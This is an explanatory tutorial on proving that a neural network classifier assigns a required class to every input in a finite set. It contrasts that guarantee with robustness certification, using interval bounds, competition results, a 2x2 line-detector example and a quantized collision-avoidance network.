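# Proving that a classifier outputs a given class for every input in a finite set

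## What is being proved: inputs, classes and the argmax rule

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one of finitely many classes. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, and one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has two. Today the function is usually a neural network followed by a short rule that turns the network's output into a class. The network is a large arithmetic formula whose constants a computer has adjusted on example data, and reading those constants seldom reveals what the classifier will do on a particular input.

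In fields such as avionics and medical diagnosis, a wrong class could hurt someone, so a high average score on test data may not be enough. An engineer may want a guarantee that the classifier outputs a given class for every input in a specified set. If the set is finite, one can try to prove this by running the classifier on every input, by having a program analyse the network's arithmetic, or by writing a mathematical proof for a machine to check. All three methods start from the same statement, and small differences in its wording change what counts as a proof.

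### From scores to a class

A neural network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights, a vector of constants called biases, and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the biases and applies the activation function to the result. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

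A classifier network with m classes outputs m real numbers, called logits, which are the raw scores for each class. Let f(x) be the list of logits on input x, and f_j(x) the score of class j. The usual decision rule is argmax, which returns the index of the largest score. With three classes and logits (2.1, 2.3, −0.4), argmax returns 2 because the second score is the largest. It would also return 2 for (2.1, 200, −0.4), since the size of the lead does not affect the result.

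The decision rule is part of the classifier, and a proof has to specify it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a network for aircraft collision avoidance, where the system takes the action with the lowest score. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) covers networks for the same kind of system but uses the action with the highest score. Under the lowest-score rule, all the comparisons below are reversed. Some two-class networks have a single output, which the rule compares with a threshold.

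Many networks put one more step between the logits and the class. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities. It replaces each logit by its exponential and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

softmax_j = exp(f_j(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_m(x)))

Softmax turns the logits (2.1, 2.3, −0.4) into probabilities of about (0.434, 0.530, 0.036), and class 2 still has the largest value. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, including ties, because the exponential function is strictly increasing and every entry is divided by the same positive number. Over the real numbers, a proof that a class has the largest logit therefore also proves that it has the largest probability, though on a computer rounding can turn different logits into equal probabilities. Leaving softmax out is also convenient. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and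 colleagues (2022) point out in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* that most of the automatic solvers they considered cannot handle exponentials. Softmax does change the size of the lead, here from 0.2 to about 0.096, so anyone who requires a minimum lead has to say whether it applies to logits or probabilities.

### The property

Let S be a finite set of inputs and c the class that the classifier should give. The property is:

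for every x in S, argmax f(x) = c

S might be 500 photographs of stop signs, with c the class "stop sign". Often different inputs call for different classes, as in a test set of digits. Then a label L(x) takes the place of c:

for every x in S, argmax f(x) = L(x)

The requirement amounts to a list of pairs, each containing an input and its required class. Grouping the inputs by required class always splits it into at most m requirements, each with a single class.

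Writers on verification use a more general form. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Liu, Strong and colleagues require the output to belong to a set Y whenever the input belongs to a set X. Albarghouthi uses a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of such conditions. The argmax property fits all three. Its input condition is that the input belongs to S, and its output condition is that argmax picks the required class.

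Here S is finite, whereas most of the literature takes X to be a region with infinitely many points, typically all slight alterations of one image. The input space containing S can still be infinite. In an exercise by Bollig, for example, a network accepts any pair of real numbers but has to compute exclusive-or (1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, otherwise 0) only on the four pairs of zeros and ones. The network may output anything at (0.5, 0.5).

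### Reducing argmax to inequalities

Class c has the largest score exactly when it beats each of the other m − 1 classes:

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every j other than c

How the other classes compare with one another does not matter. With ten classes, there are nine inequalities per input, so 10,000 images give 90,000. For the logits (2.1, 2.3, −0.4) again, if the required class is 2, the inequalities are 2.3 > 2.1 and 2.3 > −0.4, and both hold. If the required class is 1, they are 2.1 > 2.3 and 2.1 > −0.4, and the requirement is not met because the first is false.

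The margin is the score of the required class minus the largest score among the other classes. In the example, it is 0.2 if class 2 is required, −0.2 if class 1 is and −2.7 if class 3 is. All m − 1 strict inequalities hold for an input exactly when its margin is positive, so they hold for every input in S exactly when the smallest margin over S is positive.

Verification tools can check the argmax rule using differences between scores. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds a final layer to the network that subtracts each score from the score of the required class, so the tool has to check only the signs of the results. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, treats the task as m − 1 separate minimisation problems, one for each rival class. The aim in each is to find the input on which the required class has the smallest lead over that rival. If every minimum is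 positive, the property holds.

Ties need more care. With logits (2.3, 2.3, −0.4) the phrase "the index of the largest score" picks out two indices, and the classifier needs a tie-breaking rule to choose between them. Bollig makes the two steps explicit: argmax returns the set of all indices with the largest score, here {1, 2}, and the class is the smallest member of that set, here 1. Eleftheriadis and colleagues write the same lowest-index rule directly as inequalities. Class c wins when

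- f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every j smaller than c, and
- f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every j larger than c.

With two classes and ties broken toward the lowest index, the classifier outputs class 1 if class 1's score is at least class 2's, and outputs class 2 only if class 2's score is strictly greater. Breaking ties toward the highest index swaps the strict and non-strict inequalities.

| Logits | Required class | Margin | Lowest-index rule | Highest-index rule |
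|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 2.3, −0.4) | 2 | 0.2 | holds | holds |
| (2.1, 2.3, −0.4) | 1 | −0.2 | fails | fails |
| (2.3, 2.3, −0.4) | 1 | 0 | holds | fails |
| (2.3, 2.3, −0.4) | 2 | 0 | fails | holds |

Software libraries break argmax ties in different ways. ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, has a switch for the tie-breaking rule in its argmax operation, ONNX's *ArgMax*. In the documentation's example, the row (2, 2) gives position 0 by default and position 1 with the switch on, counting from 0. According to the manual page for the machine-learning library PyTorch's *torch.argmax*, the function returns the first of several equal maxima. But in the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?* a user of version 1.6.0 got the last index from a row of four zeros, and a respondent recalled that the fix came only with version 1.7. According to the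 documentation of MindSpore, another machine-learning library, the result on Ascend processors may not be the first maximum.

Authors often rule out ties by assumption. Albarghouthi assumes that there are none, and *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) assumes a strict winner at the image under study. For a particular network and finite set, the absence of ties has to be proved. It is safest to prove the strict inequalities, as Liu and colleagues require, because a positive margin means the classifier outputs class c under every tie-breaking rule. The drawback is that an input on which c ties and then wins under the tie-breaking rule counts as a failure, although the classifier does output c there.

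### Listed sets and described sets

A finite set can be listed, meaning that someone has written out its members, or described, meaning that a rule picks them out. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, includes 10,000 test images, which form a listed set. An example of a described set is "all 8-bit greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels", the format of the MNIST digits. Each such image has 784 pixels and each pixel takes one of 256 values, so the set has 256⁷⁸⁴ members, a number with 1,889 digits.

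Both sets are finite, and the property has the same form for both. They need different methods because the larger one has too many images for any computer to check one by one. The larger set is finite partly because each pixel has only 256 possible grey levels. Textbooks often let a pixel be any real number between 0 and 1, which makes the set of images infinite.

A described set can still be small. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained networks on strings of ten bits, of which there are only 1,024. Jia and Rinard used a grid of sensor readings with 860,672 points. A short table of permitted values describes the grid, and a computer can check every point. Larger sets are also not necessarily more interesting. As Albarghouthi remarks, most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and hardly anyone wants one class for all 256⁷⁸⁴ images. A useful described set is nearly always a much smaller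 part of that space.

### Why checking every member is a proof

Testing a classifier on every input in a finite set can show that it makes no errors on that set. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) repeats the objection for neural networks, because a test covers one input vector and the set of admissible inputs contains many more. The objection holds only when the tests leave out part of the set.

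If a finite set S has members x₁ to x_N, saying that the classifier outputs class c for every input in S means that argmax f(x₁) = c, and argmax f(x₂) = c, and so on up to x_N. Checking that all N statements are true therefore proves the property. This is proof by cases, which mathematicians also use to show that something holds for every whole number from 1 to 20.

A proof must cover every input in S. If 9,999 out of 10,000 images pass, the last one may still get the wrong class. If exactly one of the 10,000 fails, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it nine times out of ten. Sampling is useful for estimating how often the classifier errs, but such an estimate doesn't prove the property. Refuting the property is much easier, because a single input in S that gets another class is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it with one run.

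In the same work, *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Dijkstra considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that one has to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies his famous line by pointing out that, for a function with finitely many inputs, testing all of them does prove correctness. Dijkstra objected to exhaustive testing because it would take too long, which is not a problem with 10,000 images.

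### What makes the proof formal

Bollig describes formal methods as modelling the system and the requirement mathematically, then determining by algorithm whether the two agree. For a classifier, the model specifies the weights, layers, tie-breaking rule and kind of arithmetic, which may use exact real numbers or a computer's rounded numbers. The property specifies S and the required class of each member. Someone else must be able to check the argument that the model satisfies the property.

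A proof by exhaustive checking can be as formal as any other proof, but it has to state which version of the weights ran, which image files made up the set and what the program does with ties, so that someone else can repeat or inspect the run. An engineer's report that "we tried all the stop signs and it was fine" may be true, but it isn't a proof without these details.

When a set is too large to test every input, people use a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network by analysing its computation. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* gives the simplest account, in which a verifier returns either "true", or "false" with a counterexample. Many real verifiers can also return "unknown" when they reach no conclusion.

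A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it decides every property given enough time. Liu and colleagues define a complete verifier as one that never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property fails. They treat termination, the guarantee that the program finishes, separately.

Completeness is harder to achieve than soundness, which even a program that answers "unknown" to every question has. Suppose the smallest margin over S is 0.1, so the property holds, but the verifier saves time by using rough bounds and can only show that the margin is at least −0.3. It therefore cannot confirm the property. Liu and colleagues warn that some methods then return "violated", so that answer means little from an incomplete verifier unless a counterexample comes with it. Exact verification is hard in general. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*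 (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Running the classifier on every member of a finite set is both sound and complete, and Jia and Rinard call its results exact for that reason.

### The stated class, the true class and an unchanging class

The argmax property is that the classifier outputs the stated class, which may not be the true class. Bollig explains why nobody proves that a picture classified as a dog does show a dog. Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the network. In practice, people look at the images and label them, and the labels become L(x). A proof then establishes that the classifier agrees with the labels. If a labeller mistook a badly written 7 for a 1, a classifier that outputs 1 can be proved to have the property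 even though it is wrong about the digit.

In a few tasks, the true class has a definition. Eleftheriadis and colleagues, for example, use ten-bit strings whose true class is "True" if the string contains three or more 1s in a row and "False" otherwise. By that rule, 520 of the 1,024 strings are "True" and 504 are "False". Because the stated class is the true class here, a successful check of all 1,024 strings would prove that a network gives every string its true class.

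Another claim is that the output does not change. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* calls this label preservation, meaning that every input in some set around a fixed input x gets the same class as x, whichever class that is. A classifier that outputs "7" for every image satisfies this. If label preservation holds and running the classifier on x gives class c, then every input in the set gets c. Conversely, a proof that every input in S gets class c shows that the class does not change within S. A proof that each of 10,000 test digits gets its own label does not show whether any of them would keep its label after a slight alteration, because the altered image may not be in the set.

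## How this differs from certifying robustness to perturbations

The infinite regions in most of the verification literature come from work on robustness. Interest in robustness comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that the network misclassifies. Certifying robustness at an input means proving that no alteration up to a given size changes the class. The finite-set property also covers every input in a set, but the set is finite, and the required class is specified directly instead of being taken from an unaltered input.

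### The two statements

The finite-set property is that argmax f(x) = L(x) for every x in S. Robustness at a single input x₀ is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x₀)

‖x′ − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate, so every pixel may change at the same time by at most ε. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, each pixel can change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and white. The inputs that meet the condition form a box centred on x₀, called an ℓ∞ ball. Some researchers instead use an ℓ2 ball, which limits the straight-line distance between x′ and x₀.

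| | Finite-set property | Robustness at x₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | finitely many, possibly far apart | infinitely many, all close to x₀ |
| Required class | stated in advance, may differ between inputs | whatever the network outputs on x₀ |
| Smallest margin | the smallest of N numbers | the minimum over a continuous region |

Robustness can be defined without labels, but researchers who train robust networks usually want the predicted class to be correct as well as stable. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, requires the network to output the true label of x₀ at every point in the ball around x₀. A network that meets this stronger requirement also classifies x₀ correctly, since x₀ is in the ball.

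### Why running the network cannot settle robustness

If pixels can be any real number between 0 and 1, the ball contains infinitely many images. An engineer can test only finitely many of them, and the network may output a different class on one that wasn't tested. Those tests can cover the whole ball only if there is also a proved limit on how fast the network's scores change as the image changes.

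Rounding the pixels to 8 bits makes the ball finite, but still far too large to check image by image. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, so the ball can contain up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. A proof for the continuous ball covers all of these images.

Running the network on individual inputs can still refute robustness. An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the network's error, and brings it back into the ball whenever it leaves. If the attack reaches an input that the network assigns to another class, that input is a counterexample. If it doesn't, robustness remains unproven. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, point out that a network can withstand one type of attack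 and remain vulnerable to another.

### Interval bound propagation

A proof of robustness has to deal with the whole region at once. The cheapest way to do this is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each number in the network's calculation with a lower and an upper bound. Take a layer with two inputs, a and b, that computes two scores:

f₁ = 2a − b

f₂ = a − b

At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the classifier outputs class 1. Now let each input change by up to 0.1, so that a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. Because b has a negative weight in both scores, each score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, and highest when a is largest and b is smallest:

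- f₁ lies between 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1
- f₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

The lowest value of f₁ is above the highest value of f₂, so a few lines of arithmetic prove that the classifier outputs class 1 at every one of the region's infinitely many points. In a deeper network, these intervals become the inputs to the next layer. A ReLU replaces a negative endpoint with zero, so −0.1 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5.

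The bounds from IBP are often too loose. If each input can change by 0.15, f₁ can fall to 0.35 and f₂ can rise to 0.5, so the intervals overlap and IBP can't prove that class 1 always wins. Class 1 does always win, because f₁ − f₂ = a, which is never below 0.45. IBP misses this because it treats the two extremes as if they could happen together, when f₁ reaches 0.35 only at a = 0.45 and b = 0.55, and f₂ reaches 0.5 only at a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. IBP is sound but incomplete, and the error tends to grow with each layer.

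One remedy is to track the source of each change. Here, a = 0.6 + 0.15s and b = 0.4 + 0.15t, where s and t range from −1 to 1. Subtracting the scores cancels t and leaves 0.6 + 0.15s, which is at least 0.45. Sets in this form are called zonotopes, and Koller and colleagues use them because they enclose a network's outputs much more tightly than intervals do. They are exact for a layer like this one, but a ReLU generally introduces some error.

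Another remedy is to divide the region. Halving the ranges of both a and b gives four smaller boxes, and in each of them IBP proves that f₁ leads by at least 0.15. Branch-and-bound verifiers repeat this splitting until they have settled every piece. Many split according to whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative instead of splitting the network's inputs. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's size.

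### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually report robustness over a whole test set. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, define certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier proves that every input in the ball around the image gets the true label. The test set is finite, but each image counted requires a proof about infinitely many inputs.

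CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane and frog, has 10,000 test images, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). At ε = 2/255, the network that Melis and colleagues trained has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, or 6,508 images. Their other figures show what happens to the remaining 3,492:

- The network gets 2,079 of them wrong before anyone alters them.
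- It gets 1,082 right, but AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, finds an altered version that it gets wrong.
- For 331, AutoAttack finds no counterexample and the verifier finds no proof.

As *LiST* (2026) explains, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images on which a network is robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The true share for this network therefore lies between 65.08% and 68.39%.

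The gap between the bounds can be large. De Palma tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). At ε = 2/255, it withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of the images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of ten minutes per image certified only six of the first 500 (1.2%). Many of the others may well be robust, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

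Researchers include the bounds in training to get networks that a verifier can handle. They mostly use IBP, which gives the loosest bounds, because it has surprisingly produced better results than tighter methods. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. At ε = 8/255, the certifiable network of Melis and colleagues correctly classifies 53.69% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 73.55% for the adversarially trained network it learned to imitate. Someone who needed the right class only on the listed images would do better with the second network, even though the verifier certified none of the ten images Melis and colleagues tried on it.

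These are the best certified accuracies in the two papers for ℓ∞ balls. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs, and ImageNet64 is the much larger ImageNet collection reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Images | ε | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
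| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | SortNet, in Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | De Palma |

Verifiers can certify nearly all handwritten digits at these radii, but only about one in seven ImageNet64 photographs. None of the figures is 100%, so none proves robustness for every image in the test set.

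SortNet, which has the best result at 8/255, is a Lipschitz network, meaning that its design limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. If the margin can change by at most L times the distance moved, a margin of m at x₀ is enough to certify every input closer than m/L without a search. The best ordinary ReLU network reaches 35.84% at 8/255.

Lipschitz networks do especially well with ℓ2 balls. On CIFAR-10, BRONet-L, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), has certified accuracies of 70.6% at 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. These accuracies are not comparable with those in the table, because a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 is about 111/255 from the centre in ℓ2 distance, while the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 allows a much larger change to a single pixel. *LipNeXt* (2026) has since scaled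 Lipschitz networks to a billion parameters, so BRONet-L's accuracies are probably no longer the best.

More training data helps, though with diminishing returns. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), artificially generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and doubling the training set adds about 5% on CIFAR-10. The survey reports a best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack of 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images, but this accuracy is not certified.

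### The VNN-COMP results

Researchers compare verifiers at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced that the seventh edition would present its results in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026. The latest full report is *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), on the edition held in July 2025.

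Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. Seven tools took part in the final evaluation. The table gives their results on the 16 main benchmarks. The organisers scaled the scores so that each benchmark counted equally.

| Tool | Score | Reported as proved | Refuted | Wrong or unsupported answers |
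|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a refinement of IBP that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs instead of by constants. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this approach.

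SobolBox is the tool closest to simply running inputs. It runs the network on sample points spread evenly over the region, searches near the most extreme ones, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its team describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox reported more properties as proved than every tool except the top two, but it made by far the most errors. Because rounding differs between machines, the organisers also scored the results under a second rule, which accepts counterexamples that miss a violation by no more than a millionth. Under that rule SobolBox had 437 wrong or unsupported answers, CORA had 20, and α,β-CROWN still had none.

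A failed attack can be just as misleading. Every property in the SoundnessBench benchmark is false, but some counterexamples were deliberately planted where PGD would have difficulty finding them. A verifier that reports a proof of any of these properties probably has a bug.

The competition also includes properties that fall between robustness and the finite-set property. In the safeNLP benchmark, for example, the inputs form a continuous region, but the required class is fixed in advance. Its 1,080 tasks are about sentences that a language model has turned into lists of 30 numbers. Each task specifies a box around a sentence and its rewordings, and the network has to output the positive class at every point in the box.

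### A classifier for 2 × 2 images

Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, describe a network small enough to check both properties by hand. It sorts greyscale images of four pixels into "horizontal line", "vertical line" and "no line". Each pixel runs from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The input is [x₃, x₂, x₁, x₀], with x₃ and x₂ in the top row and x₁ and x₀ in the bottom row. Using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, they proved that the output depends only on the number

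y = 2(x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀)

according to this rule:

- "horizontal" if 5 < y ≤ 7 or 23 < y ≤ 25
- "vertical" if 9 < y ≤ 11 or 19 < y ≤ 21
- "no line" otherwise

Let S be the set of all 16 images whose pixels are purely black or white. The stated class is "horizontal" if the black pixels make up exactly one row, "vertical" if they make up exactly one column, and "no line" otherwise. The last column of the table gives the safe radius, the size below which no change to the pixels can alter the output.

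| Input | Black pixels | y | Output | Stated class | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | none | 0 | no line | no line | 1/6 |
| [1, 0, 0, 0] | top left | 2 | no line | no line | 3/28 |
| [0, 1, 0, 0] | top right | 4 | no line | no line | 1/26 |
| [1, 1, 0, 0] | top row | 6 | horizontal | horizontal | 1/24 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0] | bottom left | 8 | no line | no line | 1/22 |
| [1, 0, 1, 0] | left column | 10 | vertical | vertical | 1/20 |
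| [0, 1, 1, 0] | diagonal | 12 | no line | no line | 1/12 |
| [1, 1, 1, 0] | all but bottom right | 14 | no line | no line | 3/14 |
| [0, 0, 0, 1] | bottom right | 16 | no line | no line | 3/14 |
| [1, 0, 0, 1] | diagonal | 18 | no line | no line | 1/12 |
| [0, 1, 0, 1] | right column | 20 | vertical | vertical | 1/20 |
| [1, 1, 0, 1] | all but bottom left | 22 | no line | no line | 1/22 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | bottom row | 24 | horizontal | horizontal | 1/24 |
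| [1, 0, 1, 1] | all but top right | 26 | no line | no line | 1/26 |
| [0, 1, 1, 1] | all but top left | 28 | no line | no line | 3/28 |
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | all | 30 | no line | no line | 1/6 |

The output matches the stated class in all 16 rows, which proves the finite-set property.

The image [0, 1, 0, 0.07] has one black pixel and one that is nearly white. For this image, y = 2(2 + 0.56) = 5.12, so the network outputs "horizontal". A person would say that there is no line. The two pixels are in the same column, so any line they formed would be vertical. The 16 checks could not reveal this error because the image is not in S.

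With the top-right pixel black and the other two white, y = 4 + 16x₀, so the error begins once x₀ exceeds 1/16, or 0.0625. Brucker and Stell give 0.05 as the grey level at which the network detects a false line, but this contradicts their formula. Changing one pixel of a black-and-white image by 0.05 changes y by at most 0.8, and y is at least 1 away from the nearest threshold for all 16 images.

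To find the safe radius around the top-row line, [1, 1, 0, 0], let each pixel change by up to ε while staying between 0 and 1. The black pixels can only become lighter, which lowers y by at most 2(ε + 2ε) = 6ε. The white pixels can only become darker, which raises y by at most 2(4ε + 8ε) = 24ε. Since y starts at 6, it always lies between 6 − 6ε and 6 + 24ε, and it can reach both ends. The output stays "horizontal" for all these images exactly when

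6 − 6ε > 5 and 6 + 24ε ≤ 7

These inequalities require ε < 1/6 and ε ≤ 1/24, so the safe radius is 1/24, or about 0.0417. At 1/24, y can reach 7 and the output is still "horizontal". For any slightly larger ε, the image [1, 1, ε, ε] makes y exceed 7 and the output becomes "no line". This calculation uses IBP again, and it gives the exact range because each pixel appears only once in y.

In Isabelle, Brucker and Stell proved that the output for the top row stays "horizontal" for changes of up to 0.04. Changes of that size can raise y to at most 6.96, so the theorem covers 96% of the safe radius. For the left column, they proved a bound of 0.05, which is exactly the limit. Both theorems assume that the pixels stay between 0 and 1, and the top-row theorem would be false without that assumption. If pixels could go below 0 or above 1, changes to all four could move y in the same direction, by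 30ε in total, and the safe radius would shrink to 1/30.

The size of the margin does not indicate these limits. The network always gives a score of 1 to the winning class and 0 to the others, so the winner leads by 1 on every image, including [0, 1, 0, 0.07]. Its scores jump at the thresholds, so no finite L bounds how fast they change, and the shortcut for Lipschitz networks does not apply.

### Why neither property implies the other

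A classifier can be right on every image in S without being robust around those images. For example, the line classifier is right on all of S but is not robust at [0, 1, 0, 0] for ε = 0.07.

The same network can also be robust at an image it misclassifies. The image [0, 1, 0, 0.125] has one black pixel and one pale grey one. It gives y = 2(2 + 1) = 6, the same value as a real line in the top row, so the network outputs "horizontal". If each pixel changes by up to ε, y stays between 6 − 20ε and 6 + 26ε, and the output stays "horizontal" for every ε up to 1/26. A sound and complete verifier would certify the network as robust at this image for any such ε, although the class is wrong throughout the region.

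Robustness at every member of S would not guarantee correct answers either. Swapping the names of the "horizontal" and "vertical" outputs leaves all 16 safe radii unchanged, but the network then misclassifies all four images of lines.

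## Evidence from running every input

A computer can check the network's output on every input in the set, as the 16 hand checks did for the line classifier. This exhaustive evaluation needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture, even if the engineer cannot see the weights.

### Cost, batching and records

The total running time is the number of inputs multiplied by the time for one run, also called a forward pass. At a millisecond per input, 10,000 images take ten seconds and a million take about 17 minutes.

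Running inputs in batches is much faster than running them one at a time, because it replaces many small matrix multiplications with a few large ones. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, measured the gain on a laptop with a graphics processor. Batching cut the time per image from 103.9 to 5.9 milliseconds for VGG-19, a large image classifier, and from 33.6 to 0.17 milliseconds for Rambo, a network that steers a car from camera images. The inputs don't depend on one another, so an engineer can also divide the set among many machines.

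If the program stores the classifier's scores for every input, it can check other properties by searching those scores instead of running the classifier again. For a million inputs and five classes, the scores take up about 20 megabytes.

Anyone who doubts the result has to repeat the run, which takes as much computation as the original. They need the weights, the inputs, the tie-breaking rule, the program that generated the set, the number of inputs it produced, the library versions, the number format, the batch size and the type of processor. The last four matter because rounding can change the output class, and *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built to misbehave at one numerical precision and not at another. Recording the smallest margin and the input where it occurs also helps, because a different machine is most likely to output a different class for that input.

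### Rounding the inputs of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of another aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design reads the advisory from a lookup table that takes up gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling 2.4 megabytes, to imitate the table.

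Each network takes five numbers. If each is a 32-bit number, there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, far too many to run. Jia and Rinard made the set small by putting a rounding step in front of the network. This is input quantization. If q(x) is the grid point nearest to x, the new classifier computes

f^q(x) = f(q(x))

The network f now receives only grid points, whatever the sensors measure. Jia and Rinard used the grid of the lookup table:

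| Input | Grid values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 32, unevenly spaced from 0 to 56,000 |
| Angle to the intruder | 41, evenly spaced from −π to π |
| Intruder's heading | 41, evenly spaced from −π to π |
| Own speed | 50, 100, 150, 200 |
| Intruder's speed | 50, 100, 150, 200 |

The grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. The original training data were not available for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated a similar table with open-source software and trained two networks on it. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and the large one has seven layers of 100.

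One experiment compared exhaustive evaluation on one processor core with ReluVal running on several cores. ReluVal is a verifier that uses intervals to bound a network's outputs. The property tested, φ9, covers only a small part of the input grid.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| All 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| 60 grid points for φ9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| ReluVal on φ9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
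| Same advisory as the lookup table | 96.87% | 98.54% |

ReluVal took about 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while a pass over the whole grid took only 2.3 times as long. These figures are not strictly comparable, because ReluVal analyses the network without the rounding step, over a continuous region, whereas exhaustive evaluation proves the property only for the network with the rounding step in front. An engineer who verifies f^q and then installs f has no proof for most of the inputs that f will receive.

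Rounding gives the network less precise information about the intruder. Neighbouring angles on the grid are 9° apart, so rounding can change the angle by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 7,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of about 550 feet. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because using the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively in earlier simulations. The rounding step slows the network by about 2%. Halving the spacing of all five inputs would give roughly 32 times as many grid points, which the large network could still process in about half a minute.

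The last row gives accuracy as a share of grid points. If the required class L(x) is the table's advisory, the small network outputs the wrong class at about 26,900 grid points and the large one at about 12,600, so neither satisfies the finite-set property.

### How the set can go wrong

Property φ9 is one of ten safety properties from *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver for neural networks. It concerns a nearby intruder when the previous advisory was "weak right". Jia and Rinard define the set to check as every grid point that an allowed input rounds to. But they evaluated only the 60 grid points inside the allowed ranges, which is a smaller set.

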